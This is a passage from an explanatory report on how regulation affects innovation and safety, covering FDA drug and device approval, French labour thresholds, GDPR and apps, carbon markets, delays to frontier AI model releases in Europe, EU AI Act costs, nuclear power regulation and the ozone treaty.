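*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his model couldn't explain. Companies might have already made the easiest discoveries, thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and advances in toxicology had made testing more expensive. All three would also have affected Britain, where companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked until 1971.

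Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered for a given amount of research spending. Between 1960–1961 and 1966–1970, this number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the other causes reduced it threefold in both countries, the American law accounts for a further halving. Their full estimates imply that the law multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. The true effect may be larger, because Britain tightened its own safety rules in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for American patients.

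Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law greatly reduced innovation, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

### Medical devices moved to lighter approval

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need clinical evidence and full approval, which cost an average of $75 million in a survey of mostly young firms. The maker of a Class II device typically has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million and ten months' delay. The maker of a Class I device generally just registers its factory.

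The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower regulatory class, as it did with daily-wear soft contact lenses in 1994. Rogers compared reclassified types with similar ones that stayed in the same class.

| | From Class III to II | From Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and applications up 140% to 315% | Patents up about 62%, but not clearly in the main comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% among applicants | Up 72% among patent holders |
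| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Safety | No clear change, with a hint of more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

Some of these percentages look dramatic because the starting numbers were small. The 600% increase means that a typical device type went from attracting one new firm every ten years to seven.

Safety surprisingly improved after the move to Class I, and Rogers attributes most of the improvement to lawsuits. The maker of a Class II device could often defend itself in court by showing that it had complied with federal requirements, but it lost this defence when the device moved to Class I. Serious injuries fell more among devices from large companies, which have more to lose, than among those from small companies that could go bankrupt instead of paying. A later move to Class I, in 2015, brought no such improvement. Those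 manufacturers had already lost the defence, so the move didn't increase their exposure to lawsuits.

Small-aircraft accidents, by contrast, became less likely when manufacturers were no longer liable. The two results are compatible if pilots can do more to prevent crashes than patients can do to prevent implant failures.

The evidence is weaker for the move from Class III to II, which more closely resembles relaxing a demanding approval system. Only 12 device types made this move on the FDA's own initiative, so Rogers could easily have missed a moderate rise in injuries. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler described the safety results in an earlier version of the study as mixed and somewhat noisy.

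The FDA had also chosen devices it considered safe enough for lighter rules, and all of them were established types. The effect of relaxing the rules seems to depend on the technology's age. In Rogers's estimates, the share of reported problems that were serious tended to rise after a move from Class III to the less strict Class II if the technology was less than about 30 years old, and to fall if it was older. For a move from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. The study is good evidence for relaxing the rules on old products with familiar faults, but not for relaxing them on new technologies.

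### French firms just below 50 employees

Rules that don't regulate products can also discourage innovation. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen examined whether firms avoid innovating in order to stay below this threshold.

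"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" examines firms in France, where many labor regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. The share of firms with patents dips sharply just below that threshold. When foreign demand for their products grew, firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. This second result is more convincing, because the first could reflect other differences between firms of different sizes.

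Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The French rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Unlike the direct comparisons, these estimates depend on the model.

The rules seem to have discouraged only small improvements. Suppose a firm has 48 employees and reaching 50 would cost it €100,000 a year (these figures are invented). The firm would lose money on an improvement that required three more workers and otherwise added €60,000 to its annual profit, but it would still gain from a breakthrough that added €2 million. Aghion and colleagues found no reduction in radical inventions, which they identified by how often later patents cited them or by how unusual the text of their own patents was.

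Labour laws may differ in the kind of innovation they discourage. Griffith and Macartney (2014) compared countries and found that strict protection against dismissal reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. A firm that fears the cost of dismissing people may avoid risky projects, whereas a firm just below the size at which more rules apply has more reason to avoid small ones.

In a shorter article, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen stressed that they had estimated only the costs of the French rules, which could still be worthwhile if people value job security very highly.

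### Mobile apps and the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to protect personal data and generally to obtain consent before using it for purposes such as targeted advertising. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. They reported that over a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

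Although most apps attract few users, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so when they released fewer apps, fewer succeeded. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually be 32% lower. Apps also became less intrusive, partly because of a trend that had begun earlier, but the estimate does not include the value of privacy.

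Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and had probably overestimated the number of apps that disappeared because of the GDPR. Google changes its requirements and removes apps, so some would have disappeared without the GDPR. A control group is hard to find because the law applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

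Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers are some direct evidence that the law had an effect, but they can't confirm that it removed a third of all apps.

### Rules that change what firms invent

In 1995 the business scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead to inventions that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. They believed that pollution is often a sign of waste that managers have overlooked. In one of their examples, the American electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It found a reusable cleaning agent that improved quality and cost less.

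Critics such as the economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that companies look for savings anyway and that a few success stories prove little. Managers sometimes miss good opportunities, but a law can also force them to give up better ones.

*Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) separates three claims that people often confuse. The weak version is that environmental rules lead to some kinds of innovation. The narrow version is that flexible rules encourage innovation more than rules that prescribe a method. The strong version is that the resulting innovations leave companies better off than they were without the rule.

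"Environmental Regulation and Innovation: A Panel Data Study" (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) tested the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that environmental regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation. It used data on American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to 1991. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its research spending later rose by about 1.5%, but its patents showed no clear change. The extra research may have produced little, or it may have produced cleaner processes that firms didn't patent. Counting all patents together can also hide a shift in what firms invent. If a rule leads engineers to patent 50 cleaner engines instead of 50 faster ones, the total stays the same.

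*Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) examines the EU carbon market, which since 2005 has required large industrial plants to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Smaller plants are exempt, so the paper compares regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. It counts low-carbon patents separately from other patents.

Europe's carbon market increased low-carbon patents at regulated firms by up to 10%, without reducing their other patents. But these firms produce only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the European total rose by less than 1%. The result supports the weak version of Porter and van der Linde's claim, but it doesn't show that the firms became more profitable, as the strong version would require.

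### Federal rules and new businesses

Americans have been starting fewer businesses relative to the size of the economy since about 1980, while federal regulation has grown. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, tested whether the growth in regulation caused the decline. They measured regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules, and used software to estimate which industries each rule affected. They found that business formation had not fallen most in the industries where regulation had grown most, as would be expected if federal rules were responsible.

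Alex Tabarrok is a prominent critic of FDA drug approval, so he was unlikely to be looking for a result that favoured regulators. But the method gives an order to fill in a form the same weight as an order to run a ten-year trial, and it leaves out state rules such as occupational licences. Averaging across thousands of harmless rules could also hide the effect of a few very damaging ones. The study is strong evidence against blaming federal regulation for the general decline in new businesses, but it doesn't contradict the findings on drugs and medical devices.

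### Why the effects differ

A fixed cost of approval discourages products with few buyers, as it does in the certification of small private aircraft. It also favours firms that already know the approval system. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, applications rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA approval and by about 50% among the most experienced.

Waiting for approval is expensive even if the tests cost nothing. Suppose that a new device costs $80 million to develop and will earn $10 million a year until its patent expires in ten years. Ignoring interest, the company makes a profit of $20 million. If approval takes two of those years, the device earns only $80 million and the company breaks even.

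Ariel Stern, then at Harvard Business School, found that the first medical device of a new kind spends about 34% longer in the approval process than the second. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, reports her estimate that this delay costs the pioneer 7% of its expected lifetime revenue. As a result, small firms are less likely to go first. Regulators could reduce the penalty by publishing clear guidelines early, since part of the problem is uncertainty about what evidence they will want.

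Legal uncertainty can make firms abandon products that the law allows. One German developer told Janßen and colleagues about removing several small apps to minimise risk because the legal position was unclear. The possibility of a fine of up to €20 million, or 4% of annual revenue if that is higher, gives a small firm a strong reason to avoid doubtful cases.

The effect on innovation also depends on whether the rule applies to the harm itself. A carbon price charges firms for each tonne they emit, so any invention that cuts emissions saves them money. A French firm that hires its fiftieth worker takes on the extra duties whether or not its next product is dangerous. Pre-market approval is less targeted than a carbon price because a good drug has to go through the same trials as a bad one. But regulators can't put a price on a side effect that nobody has discovered, so they may have no better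 option.

### Delayed AI models in Europe

The best evidence on AI so far concerns when companies release their models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK.

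The total is 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. Regulation seems to have been the main cause in 56 of them. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for other languages, and three remain unexplained. Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially the use of personal data to train models. Companies had more difficulty with images, audio and live video than with text.

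The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so the difference between 11% and 7% probably reflects how regulators apply them. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to EU regulators taking longer to explain how the law applies to language models. This fits other evidence that unclear rules can discourage companies more than their wording requires.

The worst delays seldom affected the best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build products with it as soon as Americans could. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its models in the EU, far more than the average.

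The GovAI report has not had formal peer review, and its judgements about causes are tentative. They rely on public information, and companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it for a delay. *Innovation Gap* (Burke, 2025) quotes the policy analyst Bill Echikson, who blamed delays mainly on uncertainty about penalties but thought companies might also be "making a political point about overregulation".

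More importantly, the study measures access to models, not their invention. A model that reaches Europe two months late already exists, so the law may not have slowed the research behind it. The delay can still hold back European companies that want to build on the model. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* quotes John Lidiard, a co-author of the report, who wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design rules. Whether a delay is a loss depends on what effects the model would have had in the meantime.

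Delays became less common, and GovAI found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. Some models were available only to selected organisations. American export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation, although export controls are also binding rules.

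The EU's AI Act played no clear part in these delays. Its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. The researchers warn that enforcement could still create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

### Why Europe has so few frontier developers

Critics often claim that regulation explains why Europe has so few leading AI companies. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites a count of 12 developers that have probably trained a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold for the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. Seven are American and one is European.

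The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that EU regulation kept Europe from producing a rival to OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect and ten years before the AI Act became law. The AI Act also applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, so moving to California doesn't exempt a company from it. Japan and Canada, which had no comparable AI law in the early 2020s, didn't produce a rival to OpenAI either.

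A shortage of capital explains Europe's lag in frontier AI better than regulation does. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also says Europe is at a structural disadvantage in raising the money that frontier AI requires. Even under light regulation, a company couldn't train a leading model without enough money for the chips.

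Expensive energy probably matters less. Draghi reported that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so tripling the price of electricity would raise the total by 4% to 12%. A European company can also avoid high local prices by renting computing power elsewhere. Expensive electricity is therefore a larger obstacle to building data centres in Europe than to founding an AI company there.

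Europe has talented researchers, but many work for American companies. The founders of Mistral, the leading French AI company, came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Europe loses some of this talent for lack of capital, because better-funded companies can pay more and offer more computing power.

Regulation could still explain part of the gap. Investors may put less money into European companies because they expect strict rules, and differences between national laws on investment and bankruptcy make it harder to raise money across the EU. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. The AI Act is unlikely to have caused the gap, which opened before the Act existed, but other European rules may have contributed.

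### The cost of the AI Act

Nagrath makes the case against the Act for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. American firms supply most of the general-purpose models used in Europe and many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, so she expects them to bear most of the compliance costs. These include documenting how a model works, summarising its training data and giving information to companies that build on it. Chinese firms sell much less in Europe and could spend the money on research instead.

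She also objects that the EU sets the maximum fine as a percentage of a company's worldwide revenue, up to 7% for the most serious violations. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine would be about $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year its AI business was expected to earn.

A large fine is a risk for investors, but a company that obeys the law doesn't have to pay it. The American draft bill's fines of up to $1 million a day are too low, because the largest companies would hardly notice them. If the EU based its fines only on AI revenue, they would have less effect on companies that earn most of their money elsewhere. Nagrath makes a stronger case for simpler requirements, which could reduce costs without weakening the penalty for carelessness.

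Her argument relies on possible fines and who would pay them, not on measured compliance costs. Earlier estimates of those costs vary widely. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, predicted that the draft Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He relied on a study for the European Commission, which estimated that compliance could raise the cost of an AI system by as much as 17%.

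The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems and to companies that weren't already following any of the required practices. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, a 17% increase in their cost adds at most 1.7% to total spending. Neither estimate covers the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. The high-risk duties haven't begun, because the EU has postponed them until December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

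No published study appears to have measured the AI Act's effect on research spending, new firms or model releases since the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Any effect on patents and new companies will take years to appear, but an effect on release dates could appear much sooner. The UK has a similar data protection law but no AI Act, so the clearest sign would be a series of models released on time in the UK but late in the EU for reasons unrelated to data protection.

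## Rare catastrophes: nuclear power and the ozone layer

The best studies of regulation had many events to count. In each year of Cohen and Einav's seat belt study, about 35,000 people died in cars on American roads. If the deaths were independent, chance alone would move that total by only about 370 either way, so researchers could detect the effect of a law that prevented 5% of deaths, or 1,750. Nuclear regulators are trying to prevent an event that may happen once in a lifetime or never, so they have almost nothing to count.

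### The arithmetic of rare events

If an industry's annual risk of catastrophe stays constant at *p*, its chance of operating for 30 years without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰.

| Annual risk | Chance of 30 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

Statisticians usually reject an estimate of the annual risk if it would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time. Thirty years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only an annual risk above about 10%. An industry with a 5% annual risk would more likely than not have a catastrophe within 14 years, yet about one in five such industries would go 30 years without one.

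It is even harder to tell whether a rule reduced the risk. If a rule halves an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of catastrophes over 1,000 years falls from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of having none rises from 37% to 61%. Neither a thousand years without a catastrophe nor a single catastrophe would therefore show whether the rule had worked. Researchers would need roughly 20,000 years of records to tell the two levels of risk apart reliably. But if the catastrophe would kill a million people, the rule saves 500 lives a year on average.

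Researchers can learn about rare accidents sooner by combining data from many similar sites. The world's nuclear power plants have accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year). In that time, accidents destroyed the cores of five large power reactors: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, although an average based on five cases from three accidents is very uncertain. Researchers can't combine data this way for risks to the whole planet, because they have only one planet to observe.

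### What regulators use instead

**Probabilistic risk assessment** calculates the chance of a disaster from the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to it. Engineers start with a fault, list everything else that would have to go wrong and multiply the probabilities. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 50, and the crew fails one time in 10 to restore power soon enough. The core would then overheat about once every 500,000 years (20 × 50 × 50 × 10).

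As with an airliner's two flight computers, the true risk is much higher if a single cause can disable both generators. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the generators. Analysts can also leave out a sequence of failures because nobody has thought of it.

The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first full assessment of this kind. It estimated that a core would melt about once every 20,000 reactor-years, a fifth as often as the worldwide record suggests, although it covered only two American designs. In 1978 a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. But the study had also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that most worried regulators, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak. The method seems better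 at finding a plant's weak points than at estimating its total risk.

**Safety margins** don't require engineers to know how likely an accident is. Engineers decide on the worst conditions a structure should survive, then build it stronger than that. Three Mile Island's containment building, a thick shell of steel and concrete, kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, while Chernobyl had no comparable structure. A margin fails if engineers misjudge the worst conditions. Fukushima's owner had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit was about 14 metres. Nobody can say how much risk an extra metre of wall removes, so regulators also have no obvious point to stop adding more.

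**Near misses** are more common than disasters, so regulators can count them. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling but found the problem in time. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor wanted to warn other plants, but the warning had not gone out when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake 18 months later. A falling count can mean that staff have stopped reporting near misses. Regulators also need a model to judge how close each event came to disaster, so the problems of probabilistic risk assessment apply here too.

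### Licences and radiation limits

In the United States, nobody may build or run a power reactor without the approval of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its staff review the design, an independent committee of experts advises on safety, and opponents can challenge the application at a hearing. NRC inspectors work at the site during construction and operation.

Under the traditional system, a company needed one licence to build a nuclear plant and another to operate it, so it could spend billions on a plant that never opened. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never ran commercially, because state and county officials refused to help plan an evacuation. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for both licences together.

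The NRC also limits radiation doses to 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for members of the public. For about 50 years it has required companies to keep doses below these limits and "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to the dose, so no dose is completely safe.

The model is hard to test at low doses. The NRC's risk figure implies that 0.1 rem adds about 0.006 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) notes that about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway. Researchers therefore have the same difficulty detecting the effect of small doses as they do detecting a rule's effect on rare disasters.

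Whether a precaution is reasonable depends on how much it costs to avoid a dose. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports an example threshold of $5,200 per person-rem, which is one rem received by one person. A metal shield that spares each of 20 workers 0.2 rem saves 4 person-rem, so it would be worth buying for $10,000, or $2,500 per person-rem, but not for $50,000. By the NRC's risk figure, the threshold is about $9 million per death prevented, close to what American agencies spend to save a life elsewhere.

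The nuclear industry complains that inspectors and cautious managers ignore any such threshold. Zhang reports that the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, says companies often end up minimising doses instead of weighing costs against benefits.

### Deaths from nuclear power, coal and gas

Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford, compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity. One terawatt-hour is roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year, and a large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year.

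| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths from one large reactor's annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,300 from Fukushima. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths resulted from the evacuation, not radiation. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl go as high as about 60,000. That upper estimate would raise nuclear power's death rate to about 0.6 per terawatt-hour, still less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

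The coal and gas figures are less certain than they look, because they come mainly from European research published in 2007, and newer plants with better filters pollute less. Coal would still be more dangerous than nuclear power even if the coal estimate were ten times too high. The comparison includes only accidents that have happened, so a much worse nuclear accident could change the result. But nuclear accidents would need to have killed about 270,000 people for nuclear power to be as dangerous as gas.

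### Why reactors became so expensive

If nuclear power is this safe, rules that make it too expensive to build could lead to more deaths. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Even plants with the same reactor design became more expensive as companies built more of them, whereas most products become cheaper.

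Indirect costs, such as engineers' design work, supervision and temporary buildings, rose faster than equipment costs and accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes such increases largely to growing regulation. A government cost database from 1988 gives this view some support. It cites the spread of safety rules and the constant redesign they caused, but also inflexible quality checks and low morale.

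To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, whose construction cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections that directly slowed the work, and about another 30% to research and development, including a new cooling system that required a steel shell five times as thick. Most of the rest came from workers becoming less productive for other reasons. In a survey at six plants, for example, missing tools and materials accounted for 27% of workers' unproductive time.

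The 30% figure applies only to the containment building, whose direct costs were just 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so it doesn't show that regulation caused 30% of the total increase in cost. It also leaves out indirect effects of regulation. The new cooling system was partly a safety improvement, and strict rules may have contributed to the low morale. No study has produced a reliable figure for the whole plant.

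*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that costs rose much more slowly in most countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by one of the same researchers, notes that about a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and that those plants' delays and costs then soared. Safety rules therefore don't always make reactors unaffordable. Changing the rules while companies are building may do more damage than setting strict ones at the start.

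Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that Lovering and colleagues used overnight costs, which leave out interest as if the plant were built in one night. If a company spends $5 billion evenly over five years and pays 8% interest, the plant costs about $6.1 billion by the time it opens. If the company spreads the same spending over 12 years, the plant costs about $8.2 billion. Overnight costs therefore leave out much of the cost of delay, whether regulators or builders cause it. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that few independent auditors have checked the costs reported in South Korea, Japan and China.

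Recent nuclear projects had problems that regulators did not cause. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, blames cost overruns in the United States, France and Finland on heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose cost rose from an estimated $14 billion to more than $30 billion, workers installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

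### Did strict rules save more lives than they cost?

This history can be read as showing that strict rules made nuclear power safer, but the lack of a serious radiation release in the United States is weak evidence for that reading. In its favor, the containment building at Three Mile Island worked, no member of the public has died of acute radiation exposure from an American power plant, and the worst accident happened in a country with weak independent oversight. But the United States has had only about 100 large reactors at a time. If looser rules had raised the chance of a serious release from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number over 5,000 reactor-years (100 reactors running for 50 years) would have risen from 0.05 to 0.25, so the country would probably have had no such release either way.

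The opposite view is that the rules caused more deaths than they prevented, because utilities that couldn't afford reactors burned coal. Lang (2017) makes the boldest version of this case in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculating that if costs had kept falling as they did until the late 1960s, nuclear power would now cost about a tenth as much and could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. This is hard to believe, because manufacturers sold some of the early American plants at a loss to win customers, and few technologies keep getting cheaper at their initial rate for 50 years.

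Regulation wasn't the only reason utilities stopped building reactors. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly and interest rates rose. Utilities later cancelled every American reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, many of them before Three Mile Island.

Germany provides better evidence about what happens when a country abandons nuclear power. After Fukushima, its government ordered all 17 reactors to close early, and ten had shut by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data to train a statistical model that predicted how each remaining power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that fossil fuels and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100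 people a year and put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 gave a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from deaths.

The researchers calculated these deaths from the extra pollution rather than counting them directly, so the estimate depends on earlier studies of how pollution affects health. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. At the worldwide rate of one destroyed core per 4,000 reactor-years, ten reactors would have an accident about once every 400 years. Each accident would have to kill 440,000 people, seven times the highest Chernobyl estimate above, to match the deaths from pollution over those 400 years.

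The German study is strong evidence against closing working reactors while coal plants are still running. It is weaker evidence about safety rules for new reactors, because a complete ban neither shortens construction nor adds any engineering. Whether such rules lead to more deaths depends on whether they stop a reactor from being built and on what replaces it. By the figures above, building a large reactor instead of using coal in 1980 would have prevented about 190 deaths a year, but building one instead of wind and solar power today would prevent hardly any.

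### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules, partly to supply electricity to AI data centres. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* says the NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 to finish them.

The order called on the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA but keep the model, because it found no scientific basis for declaring any dose safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). The proposal would keep the ordinary dose limits but strengthen precautions for workers as their doses approached the limit. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

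The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a law that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and then tells people to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that Nieh expects little change at existing plants but says designers of small new reactors need clearer requirements. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that without ALARA, companies would lose the incentive to maintain protections for workers and the public. Both could be right, since a company that no longer has to reduce doses will save money and may let some doses rise.

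This dispute is about small, routine doses and has little to do with meltdowns. Changes to how the NRC checks a new design matter more for catastrophes:

- **Test data.** A rule completed in October lets companies reuse results from demonstration reactors run by the energy and defence departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC promises to review each design independently. But the agency is losing staff, and one of its commissioners told Congress that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".
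- **Hearings.** From 3 December, contested cases follow one of three tracks with strict deadlines. The most complex, including most applications to build a reactor, usually have an 18-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- **Outside advice.** In November the NRC limited its independent safety committee to reviews that the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" issues. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains.

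Some of these reforms probably carry little risk. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) describes a bill that would let the NRC skip the hearing on certain applications when no affected party asks for one. Narrowing the safety committee's work is harder to justify, because the NRC expects it to save only about $390,000 a year. Fukushima has cost Japan roughly $200 billion. If the abandoned reviews would have cut the annual chance of a similar accident by just 2 in a million, dropping them would cost more on average than it saved, and the change in risk would be too small to detect in accident records.

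### Civilian reactors and nuclear weapons

Critics of AI regulation, including Tabarrok, point out that governments restricted civilian reactors while they built nuclear weapons. The NRC has no authority over the American arsenal, and strict rules for power plants did not make nuclear war less likely. A regulator can make the safer use of a technology more expensive without restricting the deadlier one.

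History gives less support to the idea that restricting civilian reactors pushed governments towards weapons. The United States had its largest arsenal, about 31,000 warheads, in 1967, before the NRC existed and civilian rules became much stricter. It now has fewer than 4,000. Governments also restrained weapons by other means, including arms treaties and international inspections to check whether countries have diverted civilian fuel to bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the argument that the superpowers agreed to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

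### How countries saved the ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy it. CFCs last for decades and spread around the world, so those leaking from a refrigerator in Ohio can harm people in Australia. Each country therefore bore only part of the damage from its own CFCs, and none could protect the ozone above it by acting alone.

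The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but production for other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later agreements required a complete phase-out by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

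**Industry support.** DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long argued that the science was too uncertain to justify more rules. It began looking for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, because customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. In 1986 DuPont and an alliance of other American companies supported international limits. They expected Congress or the courts to restrict CFCs in the United States anyway, and a treaty would bind their European rivals too. DuPont could also expect to sell the substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it had much less to lose than a company that made only CFCs.

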